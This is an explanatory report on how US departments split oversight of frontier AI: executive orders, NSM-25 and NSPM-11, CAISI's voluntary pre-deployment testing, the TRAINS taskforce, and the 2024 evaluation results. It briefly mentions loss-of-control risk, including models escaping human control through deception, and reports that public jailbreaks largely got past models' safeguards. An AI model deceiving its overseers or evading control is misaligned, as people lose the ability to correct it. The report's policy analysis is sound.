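# How US executive departments divide responsibility for frontier AI

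## Which departments hold which tasks, and on what authority

The United States has no federal department for artificial intelligence. When a new AI model can break into computer networks or help a novice develop a weapon, responsibility falls to departments that Congress created for other purposes: Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, along with the intelligence agencies and several White House offices. The Commerce Department tests models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and controls exports of advanced chips. The Energy Department's laboratories employ the nuclear weapons experts. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, became responsible in June 2026 for judging which models are so capable at hacking that they need special handling.

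Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that qualifies one year will usually have dropped behind by the next. In mid-2026, the ones that officials in Washington argued over were Anthropic's Mythos and Fable and OpenAI's GPT 5.6. These models are hard to assign to a department mainly because they are general-purpose. It is clear which part of government should oversee a reactor or a vaccine, but a single AI model can write a company's software, search for flaws in somebody else's, and answer questions about virology. Several departments therefore have a fair claim to oversee part of what it does, and none has a claim to all of it.

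The fear is that such a model could contribute to mass harm. Attackers could use it to find and exploit flaws in the software of hospitals or power companies faster than the owners can repair them. It could also help someone make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Good instructions remove more of the difficulty for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, because a bomb maker still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, while someone working with a pathogen needs far less rare material. Another risk is theft, since anyone who copies a trained model's weights, the very large file of numbers that makes up the model, can run it without the developer's safeguards. In June 2026 President Trump directed the national security agencies to guard frontier models and their data centers from foreign adversaries (Government Executive, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on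 AI*, 2026). The least familiar risk, and probably the hardest to test for, is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues something its operators did not intend and they cannot correct or stop it.

### Statutes, orders and agreements

A department's authority to act on frontier AI depends on the source of its mandate. A mandate is a task that a statute, an executive order or a presidential memorandum assigns to a government body, and some of these sources are more durable than others.

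A statute is an act of Congress, and only another act of Congress can change it. An executive order is a written direction from the president to the executive branch. A memorandum does much the same thing, but the president need not publish it. *Executive Orders*, an introduction by Congress's research staff at the Congressional Research Service, says that a directive has legal effect only if it draws on a power the president already has from the Constitution or an act of Congress.

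Within those limits an order has the force of law, but the next president can "immediately revoke, modify, or supersede" it, according to the Congressional Research Service, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted in *What Can President Trump "Undo"?, & More from CRS*. The service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* gives an example. George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to notify their employees that the law did not oblige them to join a union. The next three presidents each changed the policy within weeks of taking office: Bill Clinton reversed the order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's in February 2001, and Barack Obama changed the policy again in January 2009.

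President Trump has likewise ended two of President Biden's AI directives without a vote in Congress. He rescinded Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. In June 2026 he replaced Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI, known as NSM-25, with his own, NSPM-11. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the new memorandum called the old one "outdated".

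An executive order depends on the authority and money Congress has already provided. Trump set up the NSA's classified testing of models for cyber capability with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It ends with clauses typical of executive orders. The order leaves intact any authority Congress has granted to a department by law. Agencies carry it out “subject to the availability of appropriations”, so an agency can be given a task without the money to do it. The order also creates no right enforceable in court, so a citizen cannot sue under it to make an agency carry out its task.

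Most of the relevant bodies are established by statute, but their AI tasks often are not. A future president could not abolish the Energy Department by order but could cancel most of what a predecessor had told it to do about AI. CAISI is more exposed because no statute creates it, although it is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Commerce's measurement and standards agency, which does have a founding act. When NIST announced new testing agreements in May 2026, it traced CAISI's role to directives from the secretary of commerce and to the administration's AI Action Plan, a policy document. A secretary can change such a role without involving the president. Bill text that the House Science Committee (2026) released in June would require the secretary to establish an AI center in NIST, with a list of duties that only Congress could change.

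An office can survive without a statute. CAISI, for example, has outlived the administration that founded it. Nor does a statute guarantee that an office will be active, since Congress can assign a duty and then fail to fund it.

The May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI are voluntary. They provide for pre-deployment testing, in which government staff examine a model before its developer releases it. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed earlier agreements. Developers that sign get expert testers, and perhaps some goodwill from a government that is also a large customer, but they can legally decline. The agreements also give CAISI no power to block a model's release if its testers dislike what they find. According to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the frontier companies has a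 legal duty to listen to the center.

Trump kept to the voluntary approach in Executive Order 14409, which expressly withholds authority for any mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out the obvious weakness that the government's testing has gaps if major developers decline to take part. The large American developers have so far mostly chosen to cooperate, but their cooperation depends on their present interests, which could change just when a test threatens an expensive release.

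Other offices can compel compliance, each within its own field. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls, and an exporter who ignores them risks heavy fines or prison. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, but not to AI companies. The Defense Department has leverage as a buyer, but only over companies that want the business. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 directs agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with administration policy.

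In 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, which are compulsory, to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. CAISI is part of the department, and its staff seem to have tested the model days earlier, but Transformer reports that CAISI had only a peripheral role in the decision.

### The bodies and their legal bases

President Trump ordered executive agencies on September 29, 2026, to write “Super Intelligence” in place of AI. The older names are more reliable here because the order covers only non-statutory documents, keeps the legal definition of AI, and has left agencies using both terms, as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. CAISI was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and since autumn 2026 its sign has read Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The Defense Department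 has also used “Department of War” as a secondary title since September 2025.

| Body | Main task concerning frontier AI | Law behind the body | Basis of the AI task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce: CAISI, within NIST | Tests models under voluntary agreements; leads unclassified evaluations | None for CAISI; NIST has its founding act of 1901, as amended | Directives from the commerce secretary; AI Action Plan |
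| Commerce: BIS | Controls exports of advanced AI chips | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | The same act, through rules that BIS writes |
| Defense Department | Buys models for military use and sets terms for their suppliers | National Security Act of 1947; Title 10 of the US Code | Procurement statutes; NSPM-11 |
| Energy, with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) | Supplies nuclear weapons expertise and laboratories for testing models | Department of Energy Organization Act of 1977; NNSA Act of 1999 | Statutory nuclear duties; presidential memoranda and interagency arrangements for AI |
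| Homeland Security, with CISA | Protects civilian federal networks and helps operators of critical infrastructure | Homeland Security Act of 2002; CISA Act of 2018 | The same acts for network defense; Executive Order 14409 for its part in frontier model policy |
| NSA | Judges which models cross a classified threshold of cyber capability | Presidential directive of 1952; National Security Agency Act of 1959 | Executive Order 14409 |
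| Director of National Intelligence | Coordinates the intelligence agencies; the current director also leads an AI task force | Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 | NSPM-11; presidential appointment for the task force |
| Health and Human Services | Supplies biological and medical expertise, partly through the National Institutes of Health | Public Health Service Act of 1944 | General health statutes; interagency arrangements for model testing |
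| White House offices | Coordinate the departments and settle disputes among them | National Security Council: act of 1947; Office of Science and Technology Policy: act of 1976; National Cyber Director: defense authorization act for 2021 | Presidential direction, including Executive Order 14409 |

BIS stands out in the last column because its power over chips comes directly from Congress. That may be one reason officials used export controls when they wanted to stop a model quickly.

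The NSA appears on its own line but is part of the Defense Department, and its director answers to the secretary of defense. It also belongs to the intelligence community, the group of agencies that the Director of National Intelligence coordinates. Presidential documents reflect both positions. On June 2, 2026, Trump assigned the classified testing to the secretary of defense "through the Director of NSA", so both the military and the intelligence agencies now have a role in judging frontier models. Three days later, in NSPM-11, he directed the NSA's director, the defense secretary and the intelligence director to work with industry on the security of data centers and advanced AI.

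The Director of National Intelligence has a newer role that his statute does little to explain. On October 4, 2026, Trump put the director, Jay Clayton, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), and the group answers to the president and his chief of staff. Gold (2026) reported in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that the task force has concentrated on using current law to get AI companies to behave responsibly. That is a sensible place to start, because the task force has no statute of its own and any power it has over companies must come from powers its members' agencies already hold.

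Some departments have a larger role in AI than their usual business would suggest, and others have a smaller one. The Treasury leads the clearinghouse for software flaws under Executive Order 14409. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is the administration's principal directive on AI and national security, but Trump did not address it to Commerce, which tests models, or to Health and Human Services, which knows the most about disease. The omission of Commerce is not so odd, since the memorandum mainly concerns how the security agencies use AI themselves.

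### Gaps, overlaps and turf disputes

Divided responsibility can go wrong in more than one way, and the remedies differ.

Loss of control comes close to being a gap, meaning a task that no body holds. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's official description of its work, directs its evaluations toward “demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons”. Executive Order 14409 concerns cyber capability. NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be steerable and controllable, but only those that the national security agencies adopt. None of these documents assigns anyone to check, before a public release, whether a model might escape its developer's control. The words “such as” leave the center some room to do this, and it has people who could. In mid-2026 its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's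 research on aligning models with human intentions. But because nobody assigned the work to the center's staff, they could drop it, or those who cared about it could leave, without any official having failed in a duty.

CAISI and the NSA both evaluate what models can do in cybersecurity, with CAISI leading the unclassified evaluations and the NSA conducting classified ones. This overlap is not necessarily bad, since a second team may catch what the first missed. However, it is unclear what happens if the two reach different answers about the same model, and the Congressional Research Service found the order unclear about the proper roles for technical work such as benchmarking.

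Agencies' responsibilities can overlap for years without a dispute over who holds a task, but one arose over Anthropic's blocked models. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but according to Transformer, the outcome came from a struggle for influence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on reopening access, and a deputy director of the White House's National Economic Council pushed for terms friendlier to industry.

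## The 2023 order and the 2024 memorandum, and what survived a change of president

President Biden made the first deliberate attempt to divide responsibility for frontier AI among departments on October 30, 2023, when he signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Much of the order concerns jobs, privacy and discrimination. Section 4 covers dangerous models and assigns the most work to Commerce, a good deal to Energy and Homeland Security, and relatively little to Defense.

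The order called these models "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons or by automating attacks on software. The definition also covered models that could escape human control through deception, so loss of control was part of federal policy at this stage.

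### What each department received in 2023

Commerce was well suited to part of its assignment, which was to have NIST write guidelines for building safe models and for red-teaming them, where testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. But Biden also told the secretary of commerce to require reports from any company that was developing a dual-use foundation model or showed an intent to. A company had to describe its training runs and how it protected them from attack, who held the model's weights and how they guarded them, and how the model had performed in red-team tests. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. The order did not require companies to get permission before releasing a model.

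Nobody can say before training what a model will be able to do, so Biden used computing power as a stand-in until Commerce chose a better measure. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. For clusters, it was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a little under twelve days.

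Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so Biden had to use existing powers. He chose the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct industry toward national defense needs and lets the government demand information from companies. The act was not an exact fit, because it usually concerns whether the country can make enough of what it needs in an emergency. Biden accordingly gave the purpose of the reports as ensuring the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". Still, the act allowed him to compel companies, which NIST could not do. He used a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to have Commerce propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models.

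The Energy Department had 270 days to plan tools for judging whether a model's output could pose a nuclear, biological, chemical or energy-security threat. Homeland Security had to report to the president on how people might misuse AI to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and recommend how to regulate the models. It also had to write safety guidelines for operators of critical infrastructure and set up an advisory board. The Defense Department had to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies. It was also to test AI for finding flaws in military networks, while Homeland Security tested it on civilian ones. Biden left most military and intelligence questions to a later memorandum.

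The weakness of the arrangement is clearest in biology. Commerce was to create biosecurity benchmarks, Energy was to develop evaluation tools, Homeland Security was to assess the threat, and Defense was to produce a study, while the White House science office wrote a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA. The order told these bodies to consult one another but did not put any of them in charge of deciding whether a particular model was too dangerous.

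### Who was to test for what under NSM-25

Biden signed the promised memorandum, NSM-25, on October 24, 2024. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) was partly meant to fix the earlier division of work by giving "additional clarity on agencies' respective roles and responsibilities". Biden assigned testing by type of danger and separated unclassified tests from classified ones. The separation matters because some questions are themselves secret. For example, a weapons designer who can recognize a correct answer about a warhead cannot put the question or the answer in a document that an AI company's ordinary staff may read.

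| Danger | Who was to test | Setting | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | CAISI | Unclassified | First tests by April 22, 2025 |
| Cyberattacks | NSA, through its security center | Classified | Ability to test by February 21, 2025 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | CAISI | Unclassified | First tests by April 22, 2025 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Energy, Homeland Security and CAISI together | Classified | A plan by May 22, 2025; an Energy pilot project by July 21, 2025 |
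| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy, mainly through the NNSA | Both | Ability to test by February 21, 2025; first results by April 22, 2025 |
| Autonomy: malicious behavior without human direction, or building other dangerous models | CAISI | Unclassified | First tests by April 22, 2025 |

CAISI, then still the US AI Safety Institute, was to test at least two frontier models before their release. Like all testing under NSM-25, this required the developers' agreement. The requirement was again weakest for biology, where the departments owed the president only a plan for classified tests. Biden had some reason for caution, since a foreign government might well have accused the US of working on offensive weapons. He asked the planners to make sure that nobody could mistake the tests for such work.

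Biden also made CAISI the government's main contact for AI developers. Other agencies had to send it the results of their own safety tests within 30 days, subject to the rules on secrecy. If any agency concluded that a model could do significant harm to public safety, CAISI would tell the developer and pass on recommendations. He left the agencies that wanted to use a model for national security, rather than CAISI, to judge whether it was fit for that purpose.

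The government probably chose CAISI for practical reasons. Because the tests were voluntary, it needed an office to which developers would willingly give an unreleased model. NIST does not spy on or prosecute anyone, and CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Having one main contact also spared companies from answering the same questions separately for the NSA, Energy and Homeland Security. But CAISI had no power over the developers, and it depended on the security agencies for anything classified.

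Every deadline in the table fell after Biden left office. Inauguration day came 88 days after he signed the memorandum, and the earliest testing deadline was at 120 days. Most of the 2023 order's deadlines fell in 2024, so Biden's own officials could do that work, but carrying out the memorandum's more careful division of responsibility was left almost entirely to his successor.

### What Trump cancelled, kept and renamed in 2025

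Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day, as one of 78 actions listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). NSM-25 was not on the list. Trump instead told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which to rescind. NSM-25 stayed formally in force for more than sixteen months, even though it took its definitions from the revoked order.

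Revoking the order did not by itself undo what agencies had already done under it. On January 23, 2025, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* directed Trump's advisers to look for actions taken under the order that conflicted with his policy of American "global AI dominance". Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions case by case. A NIST guideline could therefore remain in place after the order that called for it was revoked. The National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* described the full effect as still under assessment.

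The reporting duty was more vulnerable than a published guideline because companies owed the reports only while the president's instruction stood. Commerce had proposed a rule to carry out the duty but had not finalized it. The laws behind Biden's instructions remain, so a later president could issue much the same instructions again. Congress has not repealed the Defense Production Act. The cloud-provider task relied on the cyber emergency that President Obama declared in 2015, and Trump informed the House in March 2025 that this emergency was still in effect.

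The institute survived under a new name, CAISI. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced the change on June 3, 2025, as a turn to a "pro-innovation, pro-science" center. Its position in government hardly changed. NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that month that the center would stay in NIST and serve as industry's "primary point of contact" for testing, almost the same phrase Biden had used in NSM-25. MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group that favored keeping the center, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

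That is fair for cyber, biological and chemical risks. But NSM-25 had also listed "system autonomy" and risks to civil rights, and neither appeared in Lutnick's list of "demonstrable risks". He instead added the study of foreign AI systems, including any "malign foreign influence" from their use, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). In 2024 the institute had been assigned to test for loss of control. By mid-2025 Lutnick had left the subject out of its stated priorities, even though the presidential memorandum still called for the work.

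The AI Action Plan, which Trump had ordered in January, was released on July 23, 2025. Its opening, which CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reprinted with comments from the think tank's researchers, describes a race for "global dominance" in AI. The language is very different from Biden's, but the plan kept the idea that government should examine dangerous models. The White House's *AI Action Plan* page lists evaluating national security risks in frontier models among the plan's aims, along with investing in biosecurity. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a database entry on the plan, also lists interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, among its research priorities. Interpretability may eventually help with loss of control, but making it a research priority does not give anyone the job of testing a model before release.

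The plan gave CAISI a role beyond testing. The R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* describes a smaller provision that has agencies revise their internal playbooks and names CAISI among the offices concerned. The plan lacked force, however. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, praised the section on frontier risks, which warned of "novel national security risks in the near future". But Bullock described the plan's contents as recommendations whose value would depend on later executive orders and on what the agencies did.

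### Whether the 2026 memorandum replaces NSM-25

In NSPM-11, dated June 5, 2026, Trump "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance" (Office of the Federal Register, *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise*, 2026). NSM-25 is therefore no longer in force, and neither are the documents that agencies wrote to carry it out, such as the framework governing the security agencies' own use of AI. Trump gave officials 90 days to write a new policy on that use.

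NSPM-11 does not replace everything in NSM-25, however. Biden's memorandum governed the security agencies' use of AI and also divided up the testing of commercial models for dangerous capabilities. NSPM-11 mostly covers the agencies' own use. The White House text directs the Defense Department, through the NSA, and the intelligence director to write standard methods for testing AI in national security. It also provides for a test range, and for partnerships in which security agencies help willing companies protect their models, partly by vetting personnel and conducting joint red-team exercises. But it does not appoint a main contact for developers or a lead tester for biological, chemical or nuclear risk in models intended for public release. Trump also did not address NSPM-11 to Commerce or to Health and Human Services, both of which were addressees of NSM-25. A classified annex, due within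 90 days, may contain more.

Commentators disagree about the direction of the change. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from "cautious governance first" to "speed of adoption first". Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a "more cautious, custodial stance" in NSPM-11 and the executive order of three days earlier. The two readings use different starting points. The new memorandum puts much more weight on getting AI into use quickly than NSM-25 did, but the two June directives together move back toward government supervision from Trump's position in January 2025. Most of that move is in the executive order.

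The rescission probably changed less for CAISI than it might have, because in May 2026, while NSM-25 was still in force, NIST was already citing the secretary's directives and the Action Plan as the basis of the center's role. Of the three, only NSM-25 set deadlines and required annual reports to the president.

### How fragile the mandates turned out to be

The fate of the main tasks Biden assigned partly supports the common complaint that executive mandates last only as long as the president who issued them.

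| Task under Biden | What happened under Trump |
|---|---|
| Developers report training runs, security measures and test results | Ended January 20, 2025, with no compulsory replacement |
| CAISI leads unclassified testing and deals with developers | Continued under a new name; its presidential mandate ended June 5, 2026 |
| CAISI tests for dangerous autonomy | Dropped out of the center's stated priorities in June 2025; mandate ended June 5, 2026 |
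| NSA runs classified cyber tests | Returned June 2, 2026, in a stronger form |
| Energy tests for nuclear risk | Mandate ended June 5, 2026, with no public replacement; Energy keeps its statutory nuclear duties |
| Departments plan classified biological and chemical tests | Mandate ended June 5, 2026, with no public replacement |
| Defense and Homeland Security try out AI for finding software flaws | Returned June 2, 2026, as a wider program with a clearinghouse under the Treasury |
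| Agencies help protect American AI from foreign theft | Continued and expanded in NSPM-11 |
| CAISI and Energy report yearly to the president on their test results | Ended June 5, 2026, with no public replacement |

The Congressional Research Service also noted that some tasks in Executive Order 14409 resemble those in Biden's order. It described a shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, toward AI security, such as protecting models from cyberattack. That fits the table, where work on cyber threats and foreign theft resumed or never stopped, because Trump's officials worried about those too. Testing for autonomy had no comparable support among them.

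Executive Order 14409 did not restore Biden's mandatory reporting. Developers may choose to show the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. Biden's reporting duty covered planned training runs, so officials would have known about a large model before it existed. The loss of that duty is the best evidence of fragility, because it was the only measure that did not depend on developers' goodwill, and a new president could end it with one line in a list of revoked orders.

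Biden gave the NSA until February 2025 to be able to run the classified cyber tests. That instruction survived the change of president and was still in force in June 2026, when Trump assigned the agency a similar job with a 60-day deadline. The White House saw a need for a new instruction even though the old one still applied. An instruction may have little effect if nobody in the White House is pressing the agency to carry it out, even if it has not been formally revoked.

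Mandates that are easy to change also have advantages. Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations measured how much computing went into a model, which is only loosely related to how dangerous the model is. As developers learn to get the same abilities out of less computing, more dangerous models fall below a fixed threshold. Biden knew this and told Commerce to update the criteria regularly. If Congress had written the number into a statute in 2023, it would have needed another statute to correct it. Trump's order instead relies on what a model can do in a cyber test. That is a better measure of danger, at least for the one danger it covers, although a model has to exist before it can be tested. Presidents can also act fast. The Federal Register text of Executive Order 14409 sets deadlines of 30 and 60 days, a pace that Congress rarely matches.

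The mandate could keep this flexibility without resting entirely on an order, though. Congress could require developers to report and let the Commerce Department set the threshold, much as it gave BIS lasting power over exports and left the bureau to write the rules. A new president could then change the threshold, but would need Congress to abolish the duty to report. This seems the better approach for reporting, where a lapse leaves officials unaware of models in training. The case for it is weaker when choosing which dangers to test first, since the dangers change from year to year.

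A statute would not settle everything about CAISI either. The House Science Committee advanced Representative Jay Obernolte's bill on the center on June 25, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). By then Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the center, according to a report by The Information summarized in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Although the center still formally belonged to NIST, its staff were reporting to the White House by November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

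## The 2024 taskforce for national security testing

In NSM-25, Biden assigned agencies different dangers to test for, but a single frontier model can present all of them. On November 20, 2024, less than four weeks after he signed the memorandum, NIST announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to bring the testers together. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, became its chair. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, members contribute their own experts, equipment and resources, and work together on new tests, risk assessments and red-teaming exercises.

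The founding members came from five departments. Commerce took part through CAISI, Defense through the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, Homeland Security through CISA, and Health and Human Services through the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency. Energy took part through ten national laboratories, which the Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists as Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River. The laboratories' representatives were not all weapons specialists; Pacific Northwest sent an applied research psychologist and the head of its work on generative AI, according to PNNL (2024).

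NIST named five areas of risk:

- radiological and nuclear security
- chemical and biological security
- cybersecurity
- critical infrastructure
- conventional military capabilities

The list ends with "and more" but leaves out loss of control, even though Biden had told CAISI a month earlier to test models for dangerous autonomy.

The taskforce has grown since then, though it is hard to tell by how much. In May 2026 NIST added a note to its original announcement that participants now came from "more than 10 agencies". The page still lists only the founding members, so outsiders cannot check who joined. NIST named six bodies in its 2024 headline, but counting CISA and the Pentagon's AI office separately makes eight founding members.

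When the taskforce launched, Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* reported doubts about the institute's future under Trump. Both survived, but by May 2026 the taskforce was obscure enough that *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described it as new.

### How a joint test works

NIST has not published a step-by-step procedure for the taskforce. The best-documented joint test was of OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024, and later documents add some details.

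CAISI obtains the model under a voluntary agreement with the developer. It announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It would work with the UK AI Safety Institute to give the companies feedback, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The UK institute had already tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release.

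Testers may not receive the same model as the public. The early version of o1 had trouble using software tools and lacked some of the safeguards planned for release. Missing safeguards can help testers, because a refusal shows how a safeguard works but not what information the model can provide. By May 2026 developers were frequently giving CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The full terms of the agreements are not public, so it is unclear how much time testers get or whether a developer must wait for them to finish.

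For the o1 test, the American institute relied heavily on questions that outside researchers had published. Its hacking test was Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles that Stanford researchers had assembled from security competitions. The answers to public questions may be in a model's training data. By September 2025 CAISI was also using private tests that it had built with universities and other federal agencies, which it did not name.

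The other agencies supply knowledge that CAISI lacks. When the American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1, specialists from the NSA and CISA read transcripts of the model's attempts at the hacking puzzles (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They gave opinions on how hard and realistic the puzzles were, and on what the model's strengths might mean for real attacks. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and Homeland Security helped with the biology tests, but the institutes' report, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, gives no details of what they did. It credits these agencies individually and does not mention the taskforce.

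None of this help had to involve secrets, but the 2026 agreements allow testing in classified settings, where specialists could ask questions that CAISI could never publish. It is not public whether the taskforce has run such a test or who would approve the questions.

CAISI's staff run the unclassified tests themselves. They try a practice set of tasks, fix any faults in the prompts or software, and then run the full set. In many of the tasks, the model acts as an agent, taking a series of actions instead of just answering a question. The testers' software sends the model a goal and a list of tools, uses an isolated virtual computer to run the command the model proposes, and returns the result so the model can choose its next command. On Cybench, each model had ten attempts at every puzzle and could send up to 100 messages per attempt.

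The developer sees the findings before release. In 2024 the public saw them four weeks after release for Anthropic's model and 13 days after for o1. According to NIST, agencies on the taskforce regularly give feedback, but it is not public which of them receive the full results.

These agreements set no pass mark, and only the developer can act on a result under them, by fixing the model, delaying it or releasing it anyway. The two institutes warned in their o1 report against reading the results as a sign that the model was "safe or appropriate for release". Other officials who wanted to act on a result would have to use powers granted for other purposes, as Commerce did when it applied export controls to Mythos and Fable.

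### What the 2024 tests found

US AISI and UK AISI published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* on November 19, 2024, the day before NIST announced the taskforce, so the test was not the taskforce's work. It covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and how well the model's safeguards held up. The institutes' test of o1 a month later did not cover safeguards. In both tests, they ran the same tasks on older models to see whether the new model added any danger.

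| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (best comparison model) | o1 (best comparison model) |
|---|---|---|
| US: public hacking puzzles solved | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| US: improvement made to other AI models, where 100% is the most humans achieved | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| UK: "apprentice" hacking tasks solved | 36% (29%) | 36% or 46% (46%) |
| UK: software engineering tasks solved | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
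| UK: general reasoning tasks solved | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

Two figures appear for o1's apprentice score because the institutes' summary gives 36% and their technical report 46%.

o1's largest gain in hacking was ten percentage points over the best older model, a difference of only four puzzles. It solved 18 of 40, and the older model solved 14. These scores count a puzzle as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. Averaged over single attempts, the lead shrinks to five points, 35% against 30%. The puzzles that only o1 solved were all in cryptography.

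In biology, Claude mostly did worse than human experts on multiple-choice questions about laboratory research. With bioinformatics software, however, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, according to the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024). UK AISI withheld its biology results. US AISI also tested Claude's safeguards with publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, and most of them worked.

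The scores may understate what the models could do. The institutes had limited time and spent much less on each task than it would have cost to pay a person to do it, and a patient attacker could spend more.

### From safety to competition

When Lutnick renamed the center in June 2025, the purpose of its testing also changed. Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, had called safe AI "a public safety and national security imperative" when NIST launched the taskforce. Under Lutnick, the center also had to measure how the United States compared with its rivals, including how widely people were adopting foreign AI, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The AI Action Plan gave the center seventeen tasks, covering subjects that include coordination among agencies, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*.

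The center's publications show the change. In 2024 it tested whether American models could improve other AI systems, a capability close to one of the dangers that NSM-25 listed under autonomy. From September 2025 to July 2026, its main public evaluations were of Chinese models, and it used American ones mostly for comparison. CAISI did not need an agreement to evaluate the Chinese models, because their developers generally release the weights for anyone to download.

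The center's DeepSeek evaluation, published on September 30, 2025, compared three of the Chinese company's models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Announcing the results, Lutnick said "American AI dominates". The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%. The center also counted how often the models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, which the 2024 evaluations had not tested.

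The work was less partisan than that suggests, because the center's staff also published findings favorable to Chinese developers. In May, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

The same evaluation put V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI borrowed the method from school testing, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

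p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI estimated the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and each additional 400 points of ability multiplies its odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of success on any given task. V4 Pro's score was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

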